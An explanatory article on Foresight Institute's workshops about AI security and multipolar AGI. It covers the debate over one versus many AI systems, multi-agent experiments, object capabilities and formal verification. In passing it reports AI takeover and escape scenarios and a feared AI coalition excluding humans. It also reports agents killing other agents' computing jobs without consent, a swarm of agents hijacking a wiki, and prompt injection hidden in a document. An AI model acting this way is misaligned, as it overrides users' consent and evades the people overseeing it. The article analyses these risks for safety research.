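# Foresight Institute's Intelligent Cooperation workshops on AI security and multipolar AGI

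## What are the Intelligent Cooperation workshops, and who takes part?

The Intelligent Cooperation workshops are small two-day meetings about the security of advanced AI and about how people and large numbers of AI systems might cooperate. The Foresight Institute, a US nonprofit, organises them. It invites AI safety researchers, cryptographers, security engineers and funders, who listen to a day of short talks and then draft projects together. There have been four so far, three in San Francisco (October 2022, July 2023 and May 2024) and one in Berlin (July 2026).

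Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In a unipolar scenario, one AI system, or one organisation controlling it, holds decisive power. In a multipolar scenario, many AI systems, people and institutions share power and none dominates. Foresight's leaders prefer a multipolar scenario, and the workshops focus mostly on how to make it safe rather than on whether it is desirable.

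### From strategy meetings to workshops

Foresight dates from the mid-1980s (its own reports give both 1986 and 1987). It backs work it considers too early or too interdisciplinary for established funders, in molecular machines, longevity, neurotechnology, space and AI. From 2017 to 2019 it held a yearly strategy meeting on AGI. The 2018 meeting was about coordination between great powers, chiefly the US and China, and staff from OpenAI, DeepMind, Google Brain and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute attended. *Artificial General Intelligence*, the white paper on that meeting (by Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues), is mostly about governments, armies and companies. Two of its recommendations seem closer to the later workshops: wider use of seL4, a small operating-system core with a mathematical proof of its correctness, and outreach to like-minded people in cryptocurrency.

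At the 2019 meeting, held in San Francisco on 20 June, participants spent one session discussing a draft book by Allison Duettmann, now Foresight's president; Christine Peterson, who co-founded the institute; and Mark S. Miller, a computer scientist who is chief scientist of the blockchain company Agoric. In the meeting report, also titled *Artificial General Intelligence*, Duettmann, Karp and colleagues describe the draft's aim as a long-term multipolar world instead of a takeover by one AI. A seminar group then met monthly to hear talks based on the chapters. Foresight's own press published the book as *Gaming the Future*.

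Foresight Institute's web page *Gaming the Future* lists the questions its book of that name addresses: how to help civilisation cooperate better, how to help it defend itself better, and how to help it do both. Duettmann opened the first workshop with nearly the same list, adding that the answers had to hold up "in light of AI". Foresight Institute's invitation, *Join Our Foresight Crypto, Security & AI Workshop*, described the themes as loosely based on technologies from the book. So the series began as a way to work on a programme its hosts had already written down. Duettmann (2024), in *Gaming the Future*, posted a simplified version of the book on the forum LessWrong and offered it as background to Foresight's AI grants as well.

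### The four meetings

Miller chaired the first workshop, held on 4 and 5 October 2022 at the San Francisco offices of 50 Years, an investment firm. Duettmann and King (2022), in *Foresight Crypto, AI, and Security Workshop*, list a little over sixty participants and write that the workshop was meant to show specialists in cryptography, security and AI the neglected opportunities between their fields. AI did not yet dominate the talks, many of which dealt with blockchains (shared ledgers that many computers keep without a central operator) or with cryptographic tools that would have been of interest even without AI.

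The second workshop, held on 10 and 11 July 2023 at the Internet Archive in San Francisco, had sixty invited participants. Its two guiding questions, set out in the foreword to *2023 Intelligent Cooperation Workshop* (Duettmann, Peterson and Miller, 2023), were how cryptography and security technologies can help secure cooperation among people, and how the same technologies can extend to cooperation between people and emerging AIs.

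For the third, on 14 and 15 May 2024, sixty people met near the top of the Salesforce Tower, and both "AGI" and "multipolar scenarios" were now in the title. The report, Foresight Institute's *2024 AGI* (2024), has three questions:

- Which goals deserve priority if a multipolar AGI scenario is to be safe and beneficial?
- Do cryptography, security and neighbouring fields offer approaches that serve those goals?
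- Do general problems of research, such as funding, data and coordination, make the approaches hard to apply?

Foresight ended that report by looking forward to a 2025 edition, which very probably did not happen. Foresight Institute's *Workshops*, a list of past events, has only one entry for 2025, a neurotechnology meeting in San Francisco in October.

The next meeting on the subject was the Secure & Sovereign AI Workshop in Berlin, on 18 and 19 July 2026, for about eighty people. Its title drops the old series name, but Foresight lists it under the same heading as the earlier events, "Secure AI". The workshop covered three areas: AI that finds and repairs security flaws by itself; private AI, including computing equipment that people own and run locally; and decentralised AI, where many systems negotiate and cooperate. For the third area, the organisers asked which tools from economics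 and game theory are best suited to building a world where many systems do this.

### Two days, step by step

Foresight Institute's published hour-by-hour agenda for 2022 gives the clearest view of how a workshop runs. The first day began with introductions and a half-hour on goals, followed by 22 lightning talks in three 90-minute blocks, or about twelve minutes per talk. At half past four, participants spent an hour forming small working groups, each of which drafts a project and presents it to everyone else. The organisers paired people for mentoring over lunch and dinner. On the second day, the groups worked from ten until noon, had lunch, and presented their projects between one and three. The programme ended with a half-hour on next steps.

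The timetable gave people who might have met the day before one hour to form a group and two hours to work. Some probably continued over dinner, and some brought ideas they had been developing for years, but the workshop proposals are only sketches unless other evidence shows that someone built them.

In 2023 the organisers added a vote, in which attendees picked the projects they found most promising. Three of the seven won:

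- Automatically Mapping Rigorous Discourse, a tool to turn text, podcasts and videos into maps of the arguments in them;
- Personalized AI Assistant, a helper that would learn from its user's data without giving up the user's privacy;
- Preventing Collusion, a plan to study how AI agents might work together against the interests of the people they serve.

The vote shows which ideas sixty self-selected people liked after short presentations. That is somewhat useful to a funder in the room, but it provides little evidence about whether the ideas work.

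The Berlin workshop again had brief talks followed by working groups, but now in the style of an unconference, where participants set the topics themselves. The vote now carried a $10,000 prize for the top project, though Foresight's page on the event does not name a winner. Participants could also stay for a few weeks at the institute's Berlin office to keep building, which was a sensible response to the two-hour problem. Participants had to apply and pay a fee, and the organisers asked applicants who could not easily pay to tell them.

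Discussion in Berlin followed the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat ideas outside the room but may not say who voiced them. Foresight exempted some talks, which it recorded. The 2019 strategy meeting had used the same rule. The rule helps people from competing organisations speak freely, but outsiders cannot trace who proposed or opposed what.

### Who comes

Small numbers of staff from the leading AI companies attended all three San Francisco workshops. Rosie Campbell of OpenAI and Jeffrey Ladish and Kipply Chen of Anthropic came in 2022. In 2023, Jan Leike of OpenAI presented the company's effort to align superintelligent AI, days after its launch. Richard Ngo of OpenAI and Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic also took part that year. Ngo returned in 2024, when the attendees from Anthropic included Samuel Bowman and the security engineer Keri Warr.

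AI safety organisations were better represented as the series went on. Anthony Aguirre, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, attended in 2022 and 2024. The 2023 participants included Lewis Hammond of the Cooperative AI Foundation and Rick Korzekwa of AI Impacts, a group that studies AI progress. The 2024 list includes Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Adam Gleave of FAR AI, Esben Kran of Apart Research, and Ladish again, by then at Palisade Research.

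Cryptographers and blockchain builders attended from the start and in greater numbers. In 2022 they included Miller and Dean Tribble of Agoric, Juan Benet of the storage network Filecoin, Ying Tong Lai of the Electric Coin Company, and Alex Blania of Worldcoin, which scans eyes to prove that an account belongs to a real person. Gernot Heiser, listed under seL4, came from the security field. Guests from public-interest groups included Brewster Kahle, founder of the Internet Archive; Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology; and Divya Siddarth of the Collective Intelligence Project, which runs experiments in public input on AI. The economist Robin Hanson, the Fields medallist Michael Freedman, and two people from In-Q-Tel, which invests on behalf of US intelligence agencies, also attended.

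In Berlin, by contrast, none of the 37 speakers and contributors Foresight lists is listed under OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Many are from universities, small security companies and crypto organisations such as the Ethereum Foundation and Protocol Labs. The list covers a bit under half of the expected attendance, so people from the big laboratories may have been in the audience. Still, a workshop on "sovereign" AI and local computing obviously appeals to people who want alternatives to those laboratories, and perhaps less to the people who work in them.

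### Who pays

Most of the known sponsors have a stake in decentralisation. Agoric and Protocol Labs, the company behind Filecoin, sponsored the first workshop. Agoric and the Filecoin Foundation helped pay for the second, and the Internet Archive, which hosted it, is also listed as a sponsor. In 2024 the Filecoin Foundation, Protocol Labs and Agoric were sponsors again, along with the blockchain project Subspace Network. The sponsors subsidised places for junior researchers in 2023 and 2024.

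People from the sponsors also had prominent roles in the programme. Miller chaired the first two workshops while working for Agoric, which Foresight Institute's *Intelligent Cooperation Workshop 2023* names as co-host. Tribble spoke in 2022 and 2024, and Marta Belcher, president of the Filecoin Foundation, spoke in 2023 and 2024. The sponsors build decentralised infrastructure, and workshop participants discuss whether such infrastructure could make AI safer. The talks were not advertisements; in 2022, for example, the independent developer Kate Sills said that blockchains are expensive and ordinary cryptographic tools are cheap. The overlap does not make the workshops' answers wrong, but it helps explain which solutions are discussed, and the case for central control is likely to be thinner in the record than it would be elsewhere.

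### The grant programme

At the 2023 workshop, Foresight presented a new AI Safety Grant to attendees before its official launch and encouraged them to apply, optionally with the projects they had just drafted. The grant covered three areas: neurotechnology, including the emulation of brains in software; cryptography and security for AI systems; and safe multipolar scenarios, studied through game theory and simulations of many agents. In the public announcement, Foresight said it expected to grant between $1 million and $1.2 million a year.

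By late 2024 the programme had added a fourth area, the use of AI to automate research and forecasting. Foresight Institute's *New Funding Category Open in Foresight's AI Safety Grants* (2024) put the programme's yearly budget at $1.5 million to $2 million. In 2025 the page of the renamed programme, Foresight Institute's *Secure AI Grant*, listed $4.5 million to $5.5 million a year, with single grants from $10,000 to more than $300,000. For 2026 Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* gives around $3 million a year, but this also covers longevity and nanotechnology, so it is not comparable with the earlier figures. The "nodes" are shared offices with computing equipment in San Francisco and Berlin, and the Berlin workshop is part of that programme. All of these figures are planned budgets, not money paid out.

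The clearest link between a workshop and a grant is Keenan Pepper's. Pepper, then a software engineer at Salesforce, gave a talk in 2023 proposing safe test environments for "embedded" agents, meaning AI whose own machinery is part of the world it acts in. The 2024 report lists him as a grantee for "Embedded Agency Playgrounds", which is the same idea. Christopher Lakin, who attended in 2023, received money for a workshop of 13 researchers on how to define boundaries between agents formally, a topic that one of the 2023 working groups had taken up. Gleave, Kran and David Bloomin, who studies cooperation among simulated agents, were also both participants and grantees. Foresight Institute's latest call for proposals lists Heiser, Thiergart and Miller among the institute's grantees. Miller has thus co-written the founding book, chaired two workshops, worked for a sponsor and received a grant.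 Such overlaps are hard to avoid in a field this small, but they make a Foresight grant weak evidence of outside approval.

### The written record

Nearly everything public about the workshops comes from Foresight. There is a report on each of the first three, and there are video recordings of many talks. The reports summarise each talk and project they cover in about a paragraph, in the organisers' own words, and seldom include objections from the audience. In 2023, Duettmann and her co-editors warned that participants disagreed on most of the wider questions about AI safety and that the views in their report were best read as "opinion vignettes".

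The web page for the first workshop, Foresight Institute's *2022 Crypto, Security, AI Workshop*, mistakenly shows the description and questions from the 2024 meeting, and its text refers to the 2022 and 2023 workshops as past events. Anyone relying on that page would wrongly conclude that multipolar AI was the stated theme from the beginning.

The 2024 report has a worse mistake. Under the title of Ngo's talk, "What should Multi-Agent Alignment aim to Achieve", Foresight repeated the summary of Ladish's talk on deepfakes. Ngo's question is close to the centre of the series, but the report is missing his answer, and his talk is not among the eight recordings on the event page, Foresight Institute's *2024 AGI*. That page also lists Bowman, Jason Clinton of Anthropic and the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt as presenters, but the report has no summary of a talk by any of them.

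Programmes and reports differ in other years too. Duettmann and King cover 18 of the 22 talks on the 2022 agenda. The four they omit include Heiser's on security through formal verification (computer-checked proof that software meets its specification) and Ladish's on information security for AGI, both among the most relevant to AI safety. The announced programme for 2023 had an item called "Private Transactions" that matches no talk title in the report, and the report includes a talk by Fazl Barez of Apart Research but doesn't list him as a participant. Some event pages give later affiliations. The 2024 page lists Thiergart under the Security Level 5 Task Force, though she was at MIRI at the time. The public record for Berlin so far consists of the event page and eight recorded talks, with nothing on what the working groups produced.

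## Would many AI systems be safer than one?

Foresight's leaders lean towards yes, but Duettmann's published argument is more modest. In her online essay *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, she claims only that multipolar scenarios are "underexplored enough in terms of both desirability and likelihood" to deserve more attention. She observes that most scenarios in which AGI arrives within a few years end with power in one place, either because a government works closely with the leading laboratories or nationalises them, or because a single AI escapes control. Many people also think a unipolar outcome would be safer, and Duettmann does not try to prove them wrong.

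### The risks on each side

Duettmann treats the two scenarios as ends of a range. At the unipolar extreme, one global authority controls a single superintelligent system (one far more capable than any human) and keeps order through surveillance and enforcement. At the multipolar extreme, AIs and people cooperate under shared protocols, institutions and norms. A handful of national AI projects would fall in between. She argues for moving away from the unipolar extreme, which is much easier to defend than going all the way to the multipolar one.

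She grants four risks in a multipolar world:

- AI-enhanced biotechnology and cyberattack tools could give many people the means to threaten civilisation.
- Any of several AGIs might attempt a takeover, so the world would never be quite stable.
- Society could get stuck in multipolar traps, in which each party's self-interest leads to a result that is worse for all of them.
- The US could lose a lead that it might otherwise use to spread Enlightenment values by a takeover of its own.

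The last item is odd, because the permanent imposition of one set of values is also the first of seven dangers on her unipolar list. She also expects a single dominant organisation to stagnate, to attract ruthless people who compete for control of it, and to become a single point of failure for accidents and attacks. She thinks it would test its systems less thoroughly than an ecosystem would, and so would be easier for a deceptive AI to fool. She adds that rivals with weapons of mass destruction might strike first if they believed a takeover was coming. Finally, she argues that concentrated power has historically gone together with totalitarianism and genocide.

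Value lock-in seems the most serious of these arguments. Duettmann said in the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *How Will We Cooperate with AIs?* that values have improved because different groups tried different ways of living and learned from each other. A permanent central power would end that process, and she thinks we are very unlikely to get our values right on the first attempt. The first-strike argument is also good, but it concerns the transition to a unipolar world, so it should worry even someone who thinks such a world would be pleasant once it existed. The historical argument is weaker because all its examples are states that had neighbours, and nobody has observed a world government.

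We can't tell which total is larger from a count of seven risks against four, and Duettmann says the two sides are hard to weigh. A reader commented under the essay that having more AIs of the highest capability makes it more likely that at least one is well aligned, but also more likely that at least one is badly aligned. Suppose there are *n* systems, each aligned with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is misaligned is 1 − *pⁿ*, and the chance that all of them are is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. If *p* = 0.9, a single system has a 10% chance of being misaligned. With ten systems, the chance that at least one is misaligned is about 65%, and the chance that all ten are is one in ten billion.

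Ten systems are therefore much more dangerous than one if a single bad system is enough to cause a catastrophe, and vastly safer if a single good system is enough to prevent it. In practice the failures would not be independent, because developers use similar training methods and data, and this pulls both numbers back towards 10%. But the main question is still whether defenders can contain an attacker. On the podcast, Duettmann conceded that nobody knows how AI will shift the balance between attackers and defenders in the short run, and that humanity has so far "muddled through" with some luck.

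### Civilisation as a superintelligence

Miller is more confident, for historical reasons. In Foresight Institute's *Fireside chat with Mark Miller @ Vision Weekend US 2024* (2025), he said he found the vision in *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI, totalitarian. In his reading, the first superintelligence gains permanent control of the world, so philosophers have to work out in advance which goals to give it. But he agreed that the world will contain superintelligences with minds very different from ours, and that things could go very badly if the wrong ones hold power.

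Miller replies that people already live with such things in the form of human institutions. A large institution can do what no individual can, and it doesn't reason like a person even though it consists of people. Until a few hundred years ago, he said, most large institutions were tools of terrible oppression. Then people invented democracy, the rule of law, separation of powers, individual rights, auditing and double-entry bookkeeping. In his account, these all divide power and let the parts work together under rules, so that the whole serves people better than any part would on its own. The idea is older than the workshops and appears in *Civilization as relevant superintelligence* (2018), Foresight Institute's recording of an earlier talk by Miller.

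Two older arguments resemble this one. James Madison defended the separation of powers by arguing that ambition must counteract ambition. Friedrich Hayek argued that market prices coordinate scattered knowledge that no central planner could collect. Miller's position depends on something like both, because rivals must check each other and their separate knowledge must still combine into good decisions. Foresight Institute stresses, in its notes on another interview with Miller, that dispersing power is not enough and that the structure of the institutions matters.

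*Welcome New Players*, the chapter on AI in Foresight Institute's *Gaming the Future*, argues that civilisation is already a superintelligence aligned with human interests. On this view, civilisation is superintelligent because it combines the intelligence of people and institutions to solve more problems, and aligned because it increasingly favours voluntary cooperation. The chapter proposes bringing AI systems into this arrangement as new participants instead of building one AGI with perfect values. The proposal relies on much stronger computer security, and on networks and protocols that adapt human checks and balances to AI.

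Voluntary deals tend to produce Pareto improvements, changes that leave at least one party better off and nobody worse off. Duettmann expects AI to make such deals far more common. Personal AI assistants could find partners, negotiate terms and help enforce agreements, all of which now take time and money. Automation would also increase total output, so even a small share of the gains would be worth having. Miller and the nanotechnology researcher Eric Drexler call the result a "Paretotopia".

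This argument has a gap. Suppose a powerful AI can either trade with a person for a gain of *g*, or seize that person's resources, worth *r*, at a cost of *c*. Trade is better for the AI only if *g* is greater than *r* − *c*. Growth may well raise *g*, as Duettmann hopes, but it could also raise *r*, and *c* would be lower for a more capable AI. In human societies, police, courts and the victim's friends keep *c* high. The programme therefore depends on institutions that keep *c* high for AIs much more capable than the people those institutions protect.

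The comparison with institutions also has an important weakness, which is that institutions depend on people. Armies need soldiers who obey, and companies need workers and customers, so these people have some power over them. A population of advanced AIs may not need people for anything. By Miller's own account, good institutions came only after a very long period of bad ones. Duettmann said on the podcast that designing cooperation with AIs will take a lot of trial and error, and that "we don't have much time".

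Miller acknowledges another limit. He thinks a peaceful world of voluntary dealings needs a lasting advantage for defenders, which cryptography and the seL4 operating-system core show is possible in computing. He called the physical world "much more tricky" and said that where attackers have the advantage, the only remedies may be very unpleasant. Engineered pathogens are probably the most worrying case, and they fall under the first risk on Duettmann's multipolar list.

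### The debate with Yudkowsky

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, wants nobody to build superintelligence. He and Miller debated this for four hours in 2025, with Peterson as moderator. Foresight Institute's *Eliezer Yudkowsky vs Mark Miller* presents them as sharing a goal, a future in which AI benefits humanity without threatening its existence. Both also regard superintelligence as extremely dangerous, but they disagree about strategy. According to the description reposted in Lifeboat Foundation's *ASI Risks*, Yudkowsky advocates an international treaty banning its development, and Miller argues that this pause would make a single dominant superintelligence more likely, which he considers the greatest danger.

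Yudkowsky's position doesn't fit on either of Duettmann's lists, because both assume that somebody builds the technology. Miller's objection is, in effect, that a ban would lead back to the unipolar list. It seems this could happen if a secret project succeeded while its rivals obeyed the ban, or if the body enforcing the ban became powerful enough to build the forbidden system itself. Both are real problems for a treaty, but they don't make an unrestrained multipolar race safe. Someone who thinks the first superintelligence would probably kill everyone could accept both risks as the lesser evil.

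The deeper disagreement is about whether powerful AIs would join forces against people. Chapters on coalitions, the exclusion of humans and negotiating leverage take up over half an hour of the recording. Yudkowsky has long argued that superintelligences able to predict one another, or to build systems they all trust, would form a natural coalition. People could not join because they cannot verify what such minds will do, so there might be a stable balance of power that excludes them.

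This kind of trust has a mathematical basis. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, one of Foresight's links for the debate, is about programs that can read each other's code. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, yet both do better if neither betrays than if both do. One kind of program cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two such programs cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. Each can find its proof because of Löb's theorem, which says that if a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then it can prove the statement. No such proof exists for an opponent that always betrays, so the program betrays it too and is not exploited.

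In *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, Duettmann welcomes this same possibility, which she credits to Andrew Critch and colleagues. She hopes that AI assistants with readable code could make reliable commitments for their users, and so get people out of multipolar traps. So the ability that would solve one of her four multipolar problems is also the one Yudkowsky fears. Whether it helps people or excludes them depends on whether the AIs stay loyal to their users or bargain for themselves.

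Miller's best answer is probably diversity. In the 2024 conversation he hoped for many kinds of mind, each with peculiar goals and each a minority, so that each must find ways to serve its own goals by helping others with theirs. The AIs in such a world would not naturally form a single side. The reader who commented on Duettmann's essay made a related point, that humans too weak to defeat a superintelligence might still decide a conflict between two of them. This is plausible while AIs depend on people for chips, electricity and legal standing, but much less plausible once they don't, and in that case Yudkowsky seems to have the stronger argument.

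### Views from the 2024 workshop

Lisa Thiergart presented part of Yudkowsky's outlook at the workshop. Foresight Institute reports her saying that MIRI thinks researchers are unlikely to solve alignment before AGI arrives, and so wants regulation that buys time. She said a single set of rules would be more likely in a unipolar world. In a multipolar one, different players would develop different rules, which would increase the need for international coordination. She thought a multipolar world might bring more varied defences and faster innovation, but could also lead to an arms race or a race to the bottom. Her summary of the trade-off is fair, and it shows a difficulty for the multipolar side, since having many players increases the need for common rules while making them harder to agree on.

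Jeremiah Wagstaff of Humaic Labs assumed that aligned and misaligned AGI are both near. He proposed using constitutional AI, a method in which an AI judges outputs against written principles, to train AIs to govern themselves while respecting the autonomy of every other moral agent. Aligned AIs and humans would then coordinate against misaligned ones through a registry of verifiable identities, ideally on a public blockchain. The proposal aims for the good case in the calculation above, where sound systems contain bad ones. But a registry can verify an agent's identity, not its goals, and a misaligned AI with a clean record could register like any other. The scheme therefore depends on a reliable test of alignment.

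A working group that included Wagstaff, Colleen McKenzie of the AI Objectives Institute and Josh Tan of MetaGov drew a flow chart of how smaller problems, such as job losses, deepfakes that erode trust and weak cybersecurity, could lead to extinction, excessive state control or anarchy. The chart helps show why the choice is not simply between one AI system and many, since a society can slide from disorder into tyranny when frightened people demand strict control. The group proposed "risk observatories" to watch for early signs. However, the chart gives no probabilities for its arrows, so readers cannot use it to judge which outcome is the greatest threat.

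David Abecassis of Accenture and Vickram Premakumar of AE Studio proposed war games about a race to launch AGI. Language models would act as players, referees and tailored adversaries, so that designers could revise the games quickly and run many scenarios. Cryptography might let rival developers play together and learn only the broad outcome. Some of the games were meant to shape public opinion, which conflicts somewhat with using them as evidence. A game can reveal a move nobody had considered, but its result depends on the assumptions about the players built into its design and the models.

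Foresight also funded a more formal approach, giving Toby Pilditch of the Transformative Futures Institute a grant to build a computational model of many interacting agents. The model was meant to simulate multipolar behaviour and test both proposed policies and the assumptions behind AI scenarios. That is a sensible plan, because the debate depends heavily on assumptions about who can attack whom. The 2024 report describes the intended model, not findings from it.

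### Experiments with groups of AI agents

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) provides some direct evidence on a narrower question, whether one AI serving several people works better than giving each person their own. It covered 77 scenarios and up to five frontier models. The users had separate goals and shared a computing budget, a queue for merging code before a release, a clinic's calendar, or a group order or booking. There was not enough of the shared resource to satisfy everyone. Either a single "coordinator" agent served all users, or each user had their own agent and the agents could message each other. The researchers also tested "silent" teams, whose agents had no message channel, and ran most scenarios twenty times per arrangement.

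The coordinator did better in all four environments. These are the average scores for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 in three of them:

| Shared resource | Measure of success | Coordinator (Opus 5 / Sonnet 5) | Team with messages (Opus 5 / Sonnet 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Share of the best achievable job value | 64% / 32% | 30% / 12% |
| Code-merging queue | Share of the best achievable release value | 92% / 93% | 81% / 78% |
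| Clinic calendar | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% / 74.2% | 70.5% / 65.3% |

When one user made a specific request in the group orders and bookings, the coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the teams did. Silent teams reached only 7% of the optimum there and 2% on the computing budget.

Much of this was a failure to act. As computing teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%. In the group bookings, agents often committed the group before reading their messages. Other agents sent the relevant request in at least 94% of cases, but the agent making the commitment had it in view in only 47–67%. The GPT and Qwen agents also killed or shrank other agents' computing jobs without consent roughly four to seven times per run, which Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually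 scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. That is an uncomfortable result for the multipolar side, because anyone who measures only total output could mistake agents that interfere with others for an improvement.

The results for the remedies are more encouraging for the organisers. In the clinic, Paliskara and colleagues told every agent to book urgent patients the same day, to act on information from other callers, and to finish the booking before ending the call. The teams then reached 95.3% with Opus 5 and 91.8% with Sonnet 5, well above the coordinators' results. In the computing tasks, adding a lead agent helped at every team size, even when the lead could only advise. A rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of the Opus 5 bookings that had previously failed, compared with 46% for a simple rerun. Giving one lead sole control of checkout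 barely helped. So good rules sometimes did more than central control, as Miller would predict. But the experimenters wrote the rules knowing what a good outcome looked like, and nobody has that knowledge for the world as a whole.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) also bears on Miller's hope for different kinds of mind. It tested groups of nine agents that could complete up to eight jobs. Sol groups completed an average of 6.00 jobs when the agents received no number, 5.12 when all nine received the same number, and 7.25 when each received a different one. Gemini groups averaged 5.04 with no numbers and 7.25 with different ones. Haiku made the same choice in every condition, so the numbers didn't help. Identical agents in identical situations tend to make the same choice, and even an arbitrary difference can lead them to choose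 differently. A world with millions of copies of two or three models would technically be multipolar, but it might have little of the variety Miller hopes for.

### From today's agents to AGI

The coordinator in *Worse Together* was designed to be loyal to every user. It had no aims of its own and nobody was competing to control it, so the experiments leave out value lock-in, corruption and most of the other dangers on Duettmann's unipolar list. They measure how much efficiency a group loses by dividing control instead of giving it to a benevolent coordinator. Even a large loss might be worth accepting for protection against a coordinator that is not benevolent.

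The size of the loss is also a poor guide to the future. Unread messages and idle agents look like faults that better models or software would fix. When each clinic patient gave all the relevant facts in one call, GPT-5.6-terra's teams nearly matched its coordinator, at 89.6% against 89.9%. Conflicts of interest are different, because even perfectly competent agents can fall into a multipolar trap if their users want incompatible things and the agents have no way to make a binding deal.

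Today's agents cooperate badly, but that is no reason for comfort. Paliskara and colleagues point to a 2026 incident in which a swarm of agents hijacked a public wiki. Unlike the agents in the experiments, those agents shared a goal, and joint action against outsiders is presumably easier when there is nothing to negotiate. As AIs get better at making and keeping agreements, multipolar traps should become less of a problem, but Yudkowsky's coalition should become a bigger one. If the improvement is gradual, people can try out institutions on AIs that still make visible mistakes and still need human help. If it is sudden, there may be no time for the trial and error that Duettmann thinks cooperation with AIs will take.

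## How could people and AI agents cooperate without trusting each other?

People often cooperate with strangers because locks, contracts and courts limit what a dishonest partner can do to them. Many of the technical proposals at the workshops would build similar limits into software. In his 2022 workshop talk, *Computational Markets & Agoric Systems*, Miller said that the systems people use to cooperate have extremely bad security. He said attacks had stayed limited because they took human effort, and that AI was already changing that.

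### Giving an agent only the access it needs

Suppose a person wants an AI agent to summarise a sales report. On most computers, a program runs with all the permissions of the person who starts it. The agent requests the report by name, and the operating system checks only whether that person may open it. The agent would pass the same check if it requested the person's tax returns or tried to delete their photos. If the agent follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in the report, it already has the access it needs to do harm.

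An object capability is an unforgeable reference that names a resource and grants the right to use it. In a system built on these references, the agent starts with no access. When the person selects the report, the agent receives a reference that lets it read that file and do nothing else. It cannot open the tax returns, even if it guesses the file name, because it holds no reference to them. The agent can give a helper agent a weaker reference that covers only the first page, and the person can keep a switch that cancels both references.

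This follows the principle of least authority, the rule that each part of a system gets only the access its task needs. Miller has designed programming languages around object capabilities, and Duettmann and colleagues report that in 2023 he proposed using them for interactions among AI systems. At the same workshop, Brendon Wong of Cosmic described AI systems made of separate components, each with access to only the information and actions it needs.

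Keri Warr of Anthropic applied similar thinking in 2024 to the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI. A large model's weights fill terabytes, and a small part of them is little use to a thief, so Warr proposed capping how fast data can leave the computers that hold them. At 10 megabits per second, for example, a two-terabyte model would take over 18 days to copy out, which gives defenders time to notice.

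An agent with least authority can still be dishonest. The agent in the example can write a misleading summary, and if it also has a reference to the network, it can leak the report. Least authority helps less with the most useful agents, because they need more access. An assistant that arranges travel needs a calendar, an inbox and a payment card, and someone who controls it can do a lot of damage with those. People also tend to approve requests they don't understand, and Miller listed usable security and informed consent among the remaining challenges.

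### What the seL4 proof covers

Capabilities restrain an agent only if the software that enforces them has no holes. The seL4 microkernel, the small operating-system core that Miller cites as evidence that defenders can win, is built on capabilities. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), seL4 became the first formally verified general-purpose operating-system kernel in 2009.

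The central theorem is that the kernel's C code, about 8,700 lines in 2009, does only what its specification allows, whatever input programs give it. This rules out whole classes of flaws, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. Later proofs showed that the specification keeps programs from changing or reading data without the right capability, and that for some processors the compiled code matches the C. These guarantees appeal to people worried about superintelligence because they hold however clever the attacker is.

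But the theorems describe a mathematical model of a computer. They assume that the hardware works as specified, so they do not cover a memory chip that flips a bit because of radiation or an attack. The original proof also assumed that the start-up code and a few hundred lines of hand-written assembly language were correct. Information can leak through the timing of operations, and the programs that run on top of the kernel can have bugs. The version for several processor cores remains unverified, according to the undated essay *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* A superintelligent attacker would presumably try to exploit one of these gaps.

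### Cheaper proofs

The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, and few other projects could commit that much labor. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported a large reduction in the labor needed. Working with the company Theorem, Anthropic had its model Claude prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) puts the proofs at 180 million lines, roughly 900 times the length of the original seL4 proof.

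Nobody needs to read the 180 million lines. Kleppmann (2025) explained in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if an AI writes nonsense, because a small, verified program checks each proof and rejects any that is invalid. He predicted in December 2025 that AI would bring formal verification into the mainstream, and Anthropic's result came less than a year later.

The new theorems are much weaker than those about seL4. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they cover 239 test programs that call the libraries, with inputs under 64 megabytes and a model of Linux on RISC-V, a relatively simple processor design. Within those limits, the programs finish without a crash or memory error, but they could still give wrong answers. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reported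 a proof for a complete Linux program on x86, which is harder to model but much more common. Both projects worked on compiled code, so neither proof depends on the compiler being correct.

At the 2024 workshop, Evan Miyazono of Atlas Computing proposed that users state the properties they want from an AI's output and that the AI then supply a proof that the output has them. His two examples were software that doesn't crash and molecules that don't interact badly with chosen parts of a cell. The software example is now real on a large scale, but "does not crash" is an unusually convenient property because it means the same thing for every program. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and about which model. They work for a company that sells this kind of help, but they seem right. The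 molecule example needs a trustworthy model of the cell, and "negotiates fairly on my behalf" would be even harder to write down.

Most software will have no proof for some time. To help defend it, a 2024 working group on cyber defence, which included Warr and Miyazono, proposed AI tools that find flaws in open-source software and write the patches. It also proposed a research group, modelled on the AI trend-tracking organisation Epoch AI, to publish forecasts of how well defenders will cope as AI improves. Anthropic now runs a programme close to the first proposal. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), Claude looks for flaws in widely used open-source projects, outside security firms help check the findings, and the projects' maintainers get private notice and time to fix them. Warr links the group to Anthropic, but that doesn't show that the workshop led to the programme.

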